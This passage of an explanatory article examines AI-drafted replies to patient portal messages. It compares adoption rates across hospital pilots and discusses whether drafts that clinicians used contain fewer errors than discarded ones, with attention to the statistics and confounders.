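# Used and discarded AI draft replies to patients: comparing their errors

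## How does an AI draft become a message to a patient?

A portal message is a written message between a patient and a care team, sent through the health record system's secure website or app. Patients write to ask about symptoms, test results, refills and forms. HealthDay's *Patient portals now routine part of health care* (2026) describes an analysis of 140 million American patient records in which patient-written messages rose from 0.99 per patient per year in 2020 to 2.50 in 2025. Someone on the care team has to deal with each one. Since 2023 several large health systems have tried to reduce this work with a large language model, a program that produces text from written instructions. The model drafts a reply before any clinician has acted on the message, and a clinician then decides whether to start from the draft or write without it.

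In most published pilots, clinicians don't use most of the drafts. If they choose carefully, the drafts they use should contain fewer errors than the ones they discard. Whether this is true depends partly on why drafts end up used or discarded, and quality is only one of the reasons.

### From the patient's question to the sent reply

Anna Reed, an invented patient, starts the antibiotic amoxicillin on Monday for a sinus infection. On Wednesday she writes through the portal that she has had loose stools since the morning. She asks whether to keep taking the tablets and whether she can still come in on Friday for her flu shot.

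*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford's pilot in the summer of 2023 drafted replies to patients. The hospital's system passed each patient's message to Epic, the company that makes the record software. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheap model, then classified the message as general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own prompt, or written instructions for the model. The prompt also included the patient's message, chart data such as name, age, department and allergies, and the note from the last clinic visit. GPT-4, a stronger model, then wrote the draft.

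The Stanford system did not draft a reply to every message. It skipped messages that were not in English, had attachments or came from a relative or other proxy, and it occasionally ran out of computing capacity. Of the 12,844 messages that clinicians answered during the pilot, 9,621 (75%) had a draft. The rest are in neither the used nor the discarded group.

*Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring* (Snider, 2026) describes a more recent version at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, which switched to GPT-5.1 in April 2026. Emory's system assigns each message to one or more of 16 categories and builds the prompt from short snippets attached to those categories. For example, a question about changing a dose after a blood test brings in the instructions for both medications and results.

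Suppose the draft for Anna Reed opens with "Dear Angela". It expresses sympathy, explains that loose stools are a common side effect of amoxicillin, and advises her to take the tablets with food and finish the course.

The wrong name is a surface error, one the clinician can see by reading the draft. The failure to mention the flu shot is also a surface error, because anyone who has just read the patient's message can see the gap. The draft doesn't say when to get help, for instance if the diarrhoea turns severe or bloody, or if the patient's face swells. That is an error of omission, the absence of something a safe reply should contain. Nothing on the screen looks wrong, so to notice the gap the clinician has to think about what she would have written herself.

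Both kinds are among the 59 error types a Stanford team listed for AI drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) has one code for an incorrect patient name in the greeting and another for an incomplete response to the patient's query. A separate code covers missed "safety net" instructions, which tell the patient when to seek further care.

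A draft can even omit a warning because the model's instructions exclude it. After the move to GPT-5.1, Emory's staff noticed that drafts tended to anticipate worsening symptoms and add guidance about them. They wrote a new instruction telling the model to leave out precautionary advice on urgent or emergency care unless another instruction called for it. Under that rule, Anna Reed's draft would comply with the model's instructions without including a warning, and adding one would be entirely up to the clinician.

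The clinician opens the message, sees the patient's text and the draft, and can start with the draft or a blank reply. If she starts with the draft, she can correct the name, answer the question about the flu shot, add the missing advice and send it. The draft cannot go out unless she sends it. WashU IT, which serves the medical school at Washington University in St. Louis, also says that a member of the care team there reviews, edits or discards every draft before anything reaches the patient.

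### What counts as a used draft

The clinician's click is the easiest part of this process to record. Garcia and colleagues counted a draft as used whenever a clinician pressed "start with draft", even if the clinician then deleted all the text and typed a new answer.

In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a Dutch team (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 physicians in 14 specialties at a university hospital for 16 weeks, from March to June 2024. The physicians sent 919 messages and began 529 of them (58%) from the AI draft. The researchers then compared each draft with the message that was sent, using two standard measures of text overlap.

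ROUGE-1, as the researchers used it, is the share of the draft's words that appear in the sent message. BLEU-1 is the share of the sent message's words that match the draft. If 40 words of a 50-word draft reappear in an 80-word sent message, ROUGE-1 is 40/50, or 0.80, and BLEU-1 is 40/80, or 0.50.

The team suspected that some physicians had pressed the draft button by mistake, so they set a cutoff at a BLEU-1 score of 0.1, which they describe as a 10% word match. Of the 529 "used" drafts, 302 fell below it, leaving 227, or about 25% of all 919 replies. The hospital's adoption rate over the 16 weeks is therefore 58% if every click counts as use, or 25% if the draft must also meet the cutoff.

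It is less clear than the cutoff suggests how many of those 302 drafts the physicians really deleted. The median ROUGE-1 score in that group was 0.58, which on its face means that more than half of the draft's words survived. The drafts had a median of 50 words, so roughly 29 would have survived. The sent messages had a median of 37 words, so those 29 would make up about 78% of the message, far above the 10% cutoff. It is therefore unlikely that both scores are simple counts of single words. The software may have calculated BLEU in its usual form, which also rewards runs of several words in the same order, so a thorough rewording pushes the score towards zero even when many individual words are reused. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, however, describe only single-word matches.

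Their timing data suggest heavy rewriting. Physicians whose replies fell below the cutoff spent a median of 100 seconds composing them, against 74 seconds for those who kept more of the draft and 88 seconds for those who started blank. It seems safe to conclude that after many clicks on "start with draft", the physician sent a message mostly in their own words, though it is less certain that nine-tenths of the draft disappeared.

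Overlap scores also don't measure whether the text was right. The Dutch team print one draft beside the reply sent to a patient who had had norovirus and needed to send in a stool sample. The draft explained that the virus can remain in the stool for up to three weeks and advised waiting until then, but the physician's reply advised four weeks. Changing "three" to "four" in a 50-word draft would barely change either score, though it might be the only edit that matters medically.

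Stricter definitions of use shrink the used group further. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises a pilot by Afshar and colleagues in which clinicians used 17.5% of drafts overall but only 2.6% with little or no editing. Chen and colleagues sort 1,570 drafts into used and not used without defining "used", so readers cannot tell whether their used group resembles the Dutch 58% or the Dutch 25%.

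### Adoption rates and their denominators

The adoption rate is the share of available drafts that clinicians used. Stanford's 2023 pilot is widely cited for a rate of 20%, and that number is easy to misread. Garcia and colleagues worked out a rate for each clinician and then averaged the rates, so a clinician with five drafts counted as much as one with five hundred. They also report the mean counts per clinician: 59.4 replies with a draft available and 8.6 drafts used. Dividing 8.6 by 59.4 pools all the drafts together and gives about 14.5%. (This is a calculation from the published means. It fits the study's total, since 162 clinicians times 59.4 comes to almost exactly the 9,621 drafts available.)

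The two figures differ because people who answered few messages tended to use drafts more often. Suppose one clinician has 10 drafts and uses 5 (50%), while another has 190 and uses 19 (10%). The average of their rates is 30%, but their pooled rate is only 12%, because together they used 24 of 200 drafts. At Stanford, primary care pharmacists had a mean rate of 44% on about 17 drafts each, while primary care physicians and advanced practice clinicians had a mean rate of 15% on about 78 each. The averaged rate describes the typical clinician, but the pooled rate is the relevant one for comparing errors between groups of drafts, because it counts each draft once.

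Mandal and colleagues (2025) used record system logs to follow 75 health professionals at New York University's health system from October 2023 to August 2024 (*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*). Overall use of the drafts was 19.4%, and rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined its prompts. The university's own account, NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, reports more than 55,000 messages and explains that the 19.4% applies to cases where the system showed a draft.

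Rates in other pilots vary widely around these values. Hu and colleagues list a pilot by English and colleagues with a rate of 12% across 21,323 drafts. At the higher end, *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) reports a mean of 38% among 323 clinicians and support staff.

| Source | Period | Adoption rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | July–August 2023 | 20% | Mean of clinicians' own rates |
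| Garcia and colleagues | July–August 2023 | 14.5% (calculated) | Pooled replies with a draft available |
| *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* | August 2023–July 2024 | 38% | Overall mean, 323 staff |
| Mandal and colleagues | October 2023–August 2024 | 19.4% | Cases where the system showed a draft |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | March–June 2024 | 58% | 919 replies, by click |
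| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | March–June 2024 | 25% (calculated) | 919 replies, by click and text match |
| Chen and colleagues | October 2024–January 2025 | 8.4% (calculated) | 1,570 sampled drafts, "used" undefined |

The newest of these data are almost two years old, and the pilots that name their model ran on GPT-4. Publications from 2026 have more information on how widely the tool has spread than on how often anyone uses a draft. Epic's *Real results right now* reports that more than 85% of the company's customers use Epic AI, but that counts whole organisations and any AI feature, so it could include a hospital where clinicians ignore every draft. Snider gives no adoption rate for Emory's newer models. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found low adoption in live pilots and a near-universal need for editing,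 but it covers literature only to September 2025. Better models and prompts may well have raised the adoption rate since then, though the figures above give little indication of how much.

### What ends up in the discarded group

A discarded draft is any available draft that no clinician used. Clinicians read and rejected some of these drafts, perhaps because of an error, and never read others. A busy doctor who already knows the answer can press "start blank reply" without reading the draft, and the log will look the same as if she had read and rejected it.

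The Dutch timings are weak evidence that physicians often skip reading the draft. Those who started with a blank reply did so a median of 34 seconds after last opening the message, compared with 53 seconds for those who went on to keep a fair part of the draft. But the physicians who started blank could also have been answering simpler questions, and the click log cannot distinguish between these explanations.

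Many drafts also belong to messages that never got a written reply. In the New York data, the system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no response. The patient may only have been saying thank you, or the clinician may have phoned instead. Emory's policy is to phone patients whose messages mention symptoms that need further investigation, and to send a brief written reply only if staff cannot reach them, so even a faultless draft about chest pain would go unused.

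Counting drafts for unanswered messages as discarded can change the numbers considerably. The 19.4% in New York probably refers to messages that clinicians answered, since otherwise nearly every reply would have started from a draft. If so, of every 1,000 drafts, 800 were for messages that got no reply, about 39 became the start of a reply, and about 161 were for messages that the clinician answered another way. The adoption rate across all 1,000 drafts would then be roughly 4%. The discarded group would contain about 961 drafts, and for 83% of them no clinician chose between the draft and a reply of their own.

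Chen and colleagues avoided this problem. They kept a message only if the record held the patient's text, the draft and a clinician's reply, so for every discarded draft in their data, a clinician sent a different reply. Their discarded group still mixes drafts that clinicians read and rejected with drafts that nobody looked at.

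## Do the drafts that clinicians use contain fewer errors?

Chen and colleagues at Stanford made the only direct comparison so far. They found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft, so the rate was about 60% lower for used drafts. The comparison is a short passage near the end of a paper that is mostly about building an automated system to label errors in drafts. A language model counted the errors, so the result depends on what the researchers told it to count and how it counted.

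### The messages and the list of errors

The team extracted 246,588 message threads from Stanford's record system, from October 2024 to January 2025. They removed system messages, administrative events and incomplete cases, and merged duplicates. That left 146,681 triplets, each containing a message, a draft and a reply, from 11 specialties, including family medicine, oncology and gastroenterology.

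To define what counts as an error, physicians and researchers who had already studied AI drafts brainstormed a first list of 37 error codes. The team then used o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to label the errors in a random sample of 1,000 triplets with the same mix of specialties as the full set. The model went through the triplets one at a time, using the current list and proposing a new code whenever none fitted, which added 13 proposed codes. A physician then reviewed everything, merged duplicates and reorganised codes that were too broad, and coded another 100 messages by hand as part of this review.

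The final list has 59 codes in five domains: clinical reasoning, communication quality and readability, privacy and security, bias and stigmatisation, and accessibility. The original 37 codes and the model's 13 total 50, so at least nine must have come from the human review.

The codes differ a lot in seriousness. One is for a message that is too short, another is for a lack of empathy, and a third is for failing to escalate care when the patient needs it. Each adds one to the total, so the figures of 0.27 and 0.69 don't reflect how serious the faults are, and a group of drafts with fewer faults could still be more dangerous.

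### How the checker labels a draft

Chen and colleagues set aside the 1,000 triplets used to build the list and drew another 1,570 at random, again keeping the mix of specialties. The checker labelled each of these drafts in two stages.

In the first stage, a language model receives the patient's message, the draft, and chart data that was available when the draft was written, such as the patient's name, the department and the last clinic note. It judges whether the draft contains any errors and writes out its reasoning. If it finds none, the process stops and the draft counts as having zero errors. Otherwise, in the second stage, the model receives all 59 codes with their definitions and returns the ones that apply, each with a confidence score and a justification.

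A checker that caught all three faults in Anna Reed's invented draft would give it three codes, so this one draft would add three errors to its group's total.

The checker also receives up to five similar past exchanges, each made up of a patient's message and a clinician's reply, which are meant to show it how Stanford's clinicians usually handle such a request. To find them, the software converts every archived message into a list of 768 numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. It narrows the search by physician, department and specialty, then ranks the remaining messages by cosine similarity. This measure treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

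A physician reviewed the retrieved examples for 56 messages and found them helpful for about 86% of the messages. The physician also ranked each set of five examples by usefulness, and the average Kendall's tau between this ranking and the software's was 0.77. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.77 means that the software and the physician agreed on the order of roughly nine pairs in ten.

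With the past exchanges, the checker flagged 307 of the 1,570 drafts and found 1,025 errors in them. Without the past exchanges, it flagged 350 drafts and found 1,170 errors. Chen and colleagues chose the version with past exchanges to compare used and discarded drafts because its labels were closer to a physician's.

### The two error rates

Clinicians had used 132 of the 1,570 drafts. The checker found 36 errors in the used drafts, or about 27 per 100 drafts, and 989 errors in the 1,438 discarded drafts, or about 69 per 100. The rate ratio of used to discarded drafts is 0.40.

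The researchers don't define "used", so it's hard to say exactly which drafts the 132 are. They call the drafts "adapted" and "nonadapted" in the heading of the passage, but "utilized" and "discarded" in the text below it. The variables they list as kept for the analysis include the draft, the clinician's reply, the date and the department, but not which button the clinician pressed. They may have taken that separately from the system's logs, or worked out which drafts were used by comparing each draft with the reply.

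The two methods would distort the result in different directions. If the researchers went by clicks, the 132 could include drafts that a clinician opened, found to be wrong and deleted. Those drafts would raise the used group's error rate, so the drafts clinicians kept would be even better than 0.27 suggests. If the researchers went by matching text, a draft with many errors would tend to be put in the discarded group even when the clinician had started from it, because fixing the errors would leave less original text to match. Some of the gap would then come from the sorting method rather than the clinicians' choices.

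The adoption rate of 8.4% doesn't show which method they used. It is lower than the 14.5% calculated earlier from clicks in Stanford's 2023 pilot. This could mean that the definition was stricter or that clinicians had lost interest. *Poetic or Prosaic?*, a preprint about 30 primary care physicians at a large academic health system, reports that use declined over time and that the physicians used 2,264 of the 21,073 drafts they were shown (11%) between September 2023 and August 2024.

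Chen and colleagues published a later version of the Stanford paper in the proceedings of the Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing 2026. In it, they report the same error counts and acknowledge that only one physician validated the checker's labels. They still don't define "used", and neither version gives a confidence interval for the comparison.

### How much of the gap could be chance?

The published totals are enough to calculate a rough interval. The simplest method treats every error as an independent event, as if errors fell on drafts like raindrops. The uncertainty in the ratio is easiest to work out on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error depends only on the two error counts:

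√(1/36 + 1/989) ≈ 0.17

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the logarithm of 0.40. Converted back to a ratio, the interval is about 0.28 to 0.55. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the used group, because 1/36 is about 27 times as large as 1/989. Checking thousands more discarded drafts would therefore hardly narrow the interval.

This interval is too narrow because errors aren't independent. The 1,025 errors are all in 307 drafts, an average of 3.3 each, and the other 1,263 drafts have none. The checker's design contributes to this clustering, because a draft gets no codes unless the first stage finds a problem, and then it can get many. A single fault can also lead to several codes. For example, if the drafting model used another patient's data, the draft could have the wrong name, the wrong facts and no answer to the question.

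If flagged drafts occur independently and each has exactly 3.3 errors, the 36 errors provide about as much information as 11 independent observations. The variance of the total is then 3.3 times what it would be if every error were independent, so the standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 3.3, from 0.17 to 0.31. The interval widens to roughly 0.22 to 0.73.

Flagged drafts won't all have the same number of errors, though, and this variation widens the interval further. If the numbers followed a geometric distribution with the same average, about 30% of flagged drafts would have a single error, about 4% would have ten or more, and the interval would be roughly 0.18 to 0.88.

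The drafts may also be clustered by clinician, which none of these intervals allows for. Chen and colleagues don't report how many clinicians accounted for the 132 used drafts. If a few clinicians used a large share of them, and the model happened to write well for their kind of patient, the real uncertainty would be even greater.

Even the widest of the three intervals stays below 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The size of the gap is much less certain. The interval of 0.22 to 0.73, which allows for clustering, corresponds to a reduction of 27% to 78%. With the same allowance, the estimated difference is 42 fewer errors per 100 used drafts, with a range of 23 to 60.

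### How many drafts have an error at all?

A clinician deciding whether to trust a draft may care more about the chance that it has any errors than about the average number of errors per draft. One group of drafts can have a lower average than another but a larger share of drafts with errors. For example, if only ten drafts in a group of 100 have errors, with six each, the group averages 0.6 errors per draft and 10% of its drafts have an error. If thirty drafts in another group of 100 have one error each, the average is only 0.3, but 30% of the drafts have an error.

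Chen and colleagues report the number of flagged drafts for the whole sample (307) but not for each group, so estimating the split requires an assumption. The simplest is that flagged drafts have the same average number of errors, 3.34, whether or not clinicians used them. Dividing each group's errors by this average gives about 11 flagged drafts among the 132 used (8%) and about 296 among the 1,438 discarded (21%). On this assumption, the share of drafts with an error is about 0.40 times as high among used drafts as among discarded ones, the same ratio as for errors per draft.

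Other assumptions fit the published totals of 36 errors, 989 errors and 307 flagged drafts just as well. The table shows calculations for four possibilities that match these totals.

| Errors per flagged used draft | Used drafts flagged | Discarded drafts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 of 132 (5%) | 301 of 1,438 (21%) |
| 3.3 (same in both groups) | 11 of 132 (8%) | 296 of 1,438 (21%) |
| 1.4 | 26 of 132 (20%) | 281 of 1,438 (20%) |
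| 1 | 36 of 132 (27%) | 271 of 1,438 (19%) |

If flagged used drafts averaged about 1.4 errors, a used draft would be just as likely to contain an error as a discarded one. If they had exactly one error each, a used draft would be more likely to contain an error. The last row is an extreme case because it requires that no used draft had more than one error, but the published totals don't rule it out.

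There is a little support for assuming equal numbers. The checker found an average of 3.34 errors per flagged draft both with and without the past exchanges, even though it flagged 43 fewer drafts with them. The average therefore seems fairly stable when the checker becomes more or less strict. However, discarded drafts make up 92% of the sample, so this overall average is weak evidence about the used group.

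The assumption may well be wrong, because a clinician skimming a draft will probably notice at least one error and start again if there are six, but can easily miss a single error. Flagged drafts that clinicians used would then have fewer errors each than flagged drafts they discarded, and more than 11 of the 132 would have an error, so 8% is more likely to be too low than too high. The researchers could settle the question by publishing the number of used drafts with at least one flagged error.

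### What other studies compare

Most research on AI drafts does not compare the errors in used and discarded drafts. Hu and colleagues' systematic review describes studies in which clinicians rated drafts for tone, adequacy of information, potential for harm, or whether they could send the text unchanged. Guo and colleagues found 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 of AI-drafted replies, and note that researchers commonly measured message length and edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the message the clinician sent).

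*Poetic or Prosaic?*, for example, reports that used drafts were close in meaning to the final messages, but it does not measure errors in the drafts that physicians declined to use. The New York University team looked at both groups, and according to NYU Tandon, clinicians were more likely to use drafts that were shorter, more readable and more informative. A short, readable draft can still give the wrong dose, so these differences in style and content do not show whether the used drafts contained fewer errors.

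How much a draft differs from a clinician's own reply is also a poor measure of how many errors it contains. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with clinicians' replies to the same messages, using recall, the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covered, and precision, the share of the draft that matched something in the clinician's reply. On 300 real messages answered by paid experts, drafts from three small language models given minimal instructions averaged 0.26 for recall and 0.07 for precision.

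A precision of 0.07 means that 93% of the draft had no counterpart in what the clinician wrote, but that content was not necessarily wrong. One clinician might tell Anna Reed to eat yoghurt and another might not mention food, and both replies could be safe. Seegmiller and colleagues accept that good drafts can differ a lot in wording and detail, and they added a looser score for whether the draft covers the same themes, such as reassurance or a backup plan. The same small models did much better on that score, with a recall of 0.74 and a precision of 0.49.

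### Drafts from 2024 and drafts from newer systems

The Stanford drafts came from a model available in 2024 that Chen and colleagues don't name. Health systems such as Emory have since changed their models, and there is no good reason to expect a newer model to produce 0.27 or 0.69 errors per draft.

The quality of the drafts also depends on the system around the model. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared draft replies to 51 messages that patients sent to the Mayo Clinic's radiation oncology department between January and March 2026. Each message had one draft from Epic's built-in tool and two from systems that Mayo ran itself, one using GPT-4.1 and the other Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mayo's systems searched the patient's general record and the department's own cancer treatment database for relevant information before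 writing a reply. Six clinicians rated all three drafts without knowing which system had produced them.

Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 on a five-point scale of overall quality, compared with 4.27 for the GPT-4.1 system and 4.39 for the Gemini system. The clinicians thought about 28% of Epic's drafts needed no editing, compared with roughly 70% of the drafts from Mayo's systems. The researchers had removed simple administrative requests, leaving only messages that called for clinical judgement, so Epic's tool might do better on a typical inbox.

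These ratings can't be converted into errors per draft. The systems differed most in completeness and empathy and less in correctness, and Cao and colleagues did not check every draft for clinical errors. They did find some errors, including in the highly rated drafts. One Gemini draft mentioned a medication not in the patient's chart, and another told a patient to fast before a PSA test, a blood test used to monitor prostate cancer. For another patient with prostate cancer, all three systems recommended repeating that test every six months, which was wrong for his situation.

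The ratio of 0.40 might not carry over to newer systems either. If a better system reduced every kind of error by the same proportion, both rates would fall and the ratio would stay the same. But if it mainly removed the errors that clinicians notice, such as wrong names and unanswered questions, clinicians would have fewer signs of a bad draft to help them choose, and the error rates of used and discarded drafts would move closer together.

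## What else differs between used and discarded drafts?

Chen and colleagues found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft at Stanford, without adjusting for differences such as what the messages were about or who received them. Clinicians may have noticed errors and rejected the drafts that contained them. But they may also have used drafts mostly for easy messages, where the model makes fewer errors. Or they may have picked drafts for their length or tone, and those drafts may happen to have had fewer errors.

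The unadjusted rates are enough to show whether used drafts contain fewer errors. But the reason for any difference matters to a hospital that relies on its clinicians to catch bad drafts. If clinicians just use drafts for easy messages, they are as likely to use a faulty draft as a sound one when replying to a given hard message.

### How the factors connect

A causal diagram makes these explanations easier to tell apart. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

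- Errors in the draft → the clinician notices a problem → the clinician discards the draft
- Type of message → errors in the draft
- Type of message → who receives it → whether that person uses the draft
- Prompt → errors, length and tone of the draft
- Length and tone → whether the clinician uses the draft
- Length → errors in the draft

Only the top line involves a clinician catching an error. Message type is a confounder, meaning it affects both whether a draft is used and its number of errors. It can therefore make used and discarded drafts differ in how many errors they have, even if no clinician notices any.

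A factor that affects only whether clinicians use a draft can't by itself make error rates differ between used and discarded drafts. For example, a nurse who likes drafts in general will use more of them, but this won't lower the error rate of used drafts unless the drafts she receives are better than average.

### A gap without any error detection

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 drafts. Of these, 300 concern scheduling and average 0.2 errors each, while 700 are clinical and average 0.8. Clinicians ignore errors completely, but use 30% of the scheduling drafts and 3% of the clinical ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

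| | Scheduling | Clinical | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used drafts | 90 | 21 | 111 |
| Errors in used drafts | 18 | 16.8 | 34.8 |
| Discarded drafts | 210 | 679 | 889 |
| Errors in discarded drafts | 42 | 543.2 | 585.2 |

The 111 used drafts average 0.31 errors each (34.8 in total), and the 889 discarded drafts average 0.66 (585.2 in total). The ratio is 0.48, not far from Stanford's 0.40, even though nobody in this hospital has rejected a draft because of an error. The averages differ because 81% of the used drafts are about scheduling, compared with 24% of the discarded ones.

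The example assumes that clinical (hard) drafts have four times as many errors as scheduling (easy) drafts. With two types of message and no error detection, the ratio of used to discarded error rates can't fall below the ratio of easy to hard error rates, which is 0.25 here. It reaches that limit only if every used draft is easy and every discarded draft is hard. So for message type alone to produce Stanford's 0.40, hard messages would need at least 2.5 times as many errors per draft as easy ones, and in practice more, because clinicians at every hospital use some hard drafts or discard some easy ones.

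### Are drafts for easy messages better?

AI replies to easy questions are usually better than replies to difficult ones, but the published differences are smaller than the fourfold one in the example. Scott, Muncey and colleagues (2024) found this pattern for ChatGPT in *Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Urology Patient In-Basket Messages*, in which five urologists judged its answers to 100 real messages. They accepted 56% of the answers to easy questions and 34% of those to difficult ones, according to HealthDay's *ChatGPT Provides Acceptable Answers to Half of Patient Urology Questions* (2024).

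They therefore rejected 44% and 66%, a ratio of 0.67. If errors per draft followed the same ratio, message difficulty alone could make the error rate at most a third lower for used drafts than for discarded ones. But errors per draft could differ more, because an unacceptable answer to a hard question may contain several errors.

The size of the difference also depends on which system writes the drafts. In the Mayo Clinic comparison, Cao and colleagues asked clinicians to rate each message's difficulty from 1 to 5. For each point of difficulty, the completeness rating of Epic's drafts fell by 0.26 points, while those of Mayo's own two systems fell by 0.04 and less than 0.01. Overall quality fell with difficulty for all three. A hospital with a better system might therefore see less confounding from message difficulty, at least for errors of omission.

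AI drafts can be worse for administrative messages than for others. Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, had two physicians review 201 drafts written by GPT-3.5 for primary care messages at Ohio State University. The physicians found faults in the information in 53% of drafts for "clerical" messages, compared with 40% for all others. On average, they said they would use 45% of the clerical drafts and 57% of the rest.

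Clerical messages in that study included requests about medications, test results and paperwork, while scheduling would have fallen into the other group. AI drafts seem particularly weak on test results. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024), 16 primary care physicians in New York rated replies without knowing whether a person or GPT-4 had written them, and GPT-4's drafts did poorly on laboratory results.

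If clinicians in a live inbox used many drafts about test results, message type could hide a real difference in error rates instead of creating a false one. These four studies measured quality in separate reviews, so they don't show which types of message clinicians prefer to answer with a draft.

### Roles and specialties

In Stanford's 2023 pilot, clinical pharmacists used drafts about three times as often as primary care physicians and advanced practice clinicians. This difference adds little confounding because there were only eight pharmacists, with few messages each. The ten gastroenterology nurses are a much larger source. Garcia and colleagues report that these nurses averaged 191 replies with a draft available and used 45 of the drafts.

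Multiplying the published means by the number of people in each role gives roughly 1,400 used drafts, of which the ten nurses accounted for about 450 (32%). They accounted for only 18% of the discarded drafts. If the nurses' drafts had half as many errors as everyone else's, and nobody noticed any errors, used drafts would have about 8% fewer errors than discarded drafts. Even if the nurses' drafts had no errors, the difference would be less than 20%. Role differences like those in the 2023 pilot could therefore explain only a small part of a 60% gap, although the later Stanford sample covers more specialties and may have a different mix of roles.

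In *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*, English, Laughlin and colleagues (2024) surveyed 69 staff in nine Colorado clinics about drafts from GPT-4. Eleven of 12 nurses agreed that they could reply more quickly with the drafts, compared with seven of 14 medical assistants and 20 of 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians. Eight of the nurses thought there was minimal risk of giving incorrect information, but only two of the medical assistants and 12 of the physicians and advanced practice clinicians did.

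The nurses may have received better drafts, or they may have noticed fewer errors. English and colleagues suggest that physicians tend to receive the complex messages, which are harder for the model. If so, the difference between nurses and physicians partly reflects the types of messages they receive. English and colleagues don't report adoption by role, so it isn't clear whether the nurses' enthusiasm led to more use. Stanford's four primary care nurses used only 11% of their drafts on average, which suggests that nurses do rather different work from clinic to clinic.

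Specialties can differ even more. In the Dutch hospital, Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found that oncologists started from the draft in 21% of replies and neurologists in 95%, although the system used the same prompts for every specialty. The Stanford sample as a whole matched the archive's mix of specialties, but the used drafts were not matched separately, so one specialty could have supplied most of the 132 used drafts.

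### Length and tone

Longer drafts have more chances to contain errors. If every sentence had a 5% chance of containing one error, a four-sentence draft would average 0.2 errors and a 12-sentence draft 0.6. A clinician who always chose short drafts would seem good at avoiding errors, even without checking any facts.

There is some evidence that clinicians do choose this way. NYU Tandon reports that physicians tended to prefer concise, neutral drafts, while support staff were more receptive to a warmer tone. In Stanford's 2023 survey, eight of the 11 comments about length were negative. But length made little difference in the Dutch hospital, where the median draft had 49 words when physicians started with a blank reply and 50 to 53 words when they started from the draft.

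Short drafts aren't always safer either. Anna Reed's draft would need to be longer to answer her question about the flu shot and tell her when to seek help. New York staff preferred drafts with more information, so they weren't just picking the shortest ones.

Physicians disagree about the tone of the drafts. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes physicians in San Diego who were put off by the "overly nice" drafts and one who liked sending them. In one of the paper's examples, a physician kept the draft's friendly remarks about a holiday weekend and a trip to Thailand but rewrote the advice about a drug dose. A physician can apparently use a draft for its pleasantries while disagreeing with its clinical content.

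### Prompts, habits and time pressure

When a hospital improves its prompts, the new drafts may contain fewer errors and also be used more often. In New York, use rose with better prompts, and it rose most among physicians, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*. Pooling drafts from before and after a prompt change would make used drafts seem to have fewer errors, because a larger share of them would come from the later period.

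The effect is probably modest. If the system wrote 1,000 drafts in each period, clinicians used 12% and then 20% of them, as in New York, and the new prompt halved the error rate from 0.8 to 0.4 errors per draft, used drafts would average 0.55 errors and discarded ones 0.61, a difference of about 10%. Stanford's drafts came from only a few months, which left less time for prompts to change. Use also doesn't always rise with better prompts. *Poetic or Prosaic?* reports a decline despite several refinements.

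Clinicians vary widely in how often they use drafts. In Stanford's 2023 pilot, the standard deviation of their adoption rates was 27 percentage points, which is larger than the average rate. Physicians also disagree about which drafts are worth using. Lee and colleagues' two reviewers would have used similar shares of the non-clerical drafts (53% and 60%), but often not the same ones. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.26 for these drafts and 0.81 for clerical ones. Small and colleagues found almost no agreement among their physicians about usability, with an intraclass correlation of 0.012, where 1 is perfect agreement.

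If obvious errors decided most choices, physicians reading the same draft should agree more often than this. But the reviewers were not answering their own patients, and Lee and colleagues' reviewers had no charts to check, so they may have relied on taste more than they would at work.

Some clinicians' habits can also hide the careful choices of others. If one clinician starts from every draft and another never looks at them, good and bad drafts end up in both the used and discarded groups. If the two clinicians' drafts are of similar quality, this makes the groups more alike, even if everyone else in the clinic chooses well.

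Time pressure could be linked to errors indirectly, if the busiest clinics also receive the hardest messages, but it can't change the errors in a draft the model has already written. It could also affect how many errors the clinician notices. A hurried clinician might show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the scrutiny it needs, or she might just as easily ignore the draft and write a short reply of her own.

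Evidence from pathology doesn't settle which is more likely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but did make participants rely more heavily on the AI's advice. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) cites some earlier studies in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and others in which they relied on it less. Neither experiment involved patient messages or let participants start with a blank reply.

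### Comparing like with like

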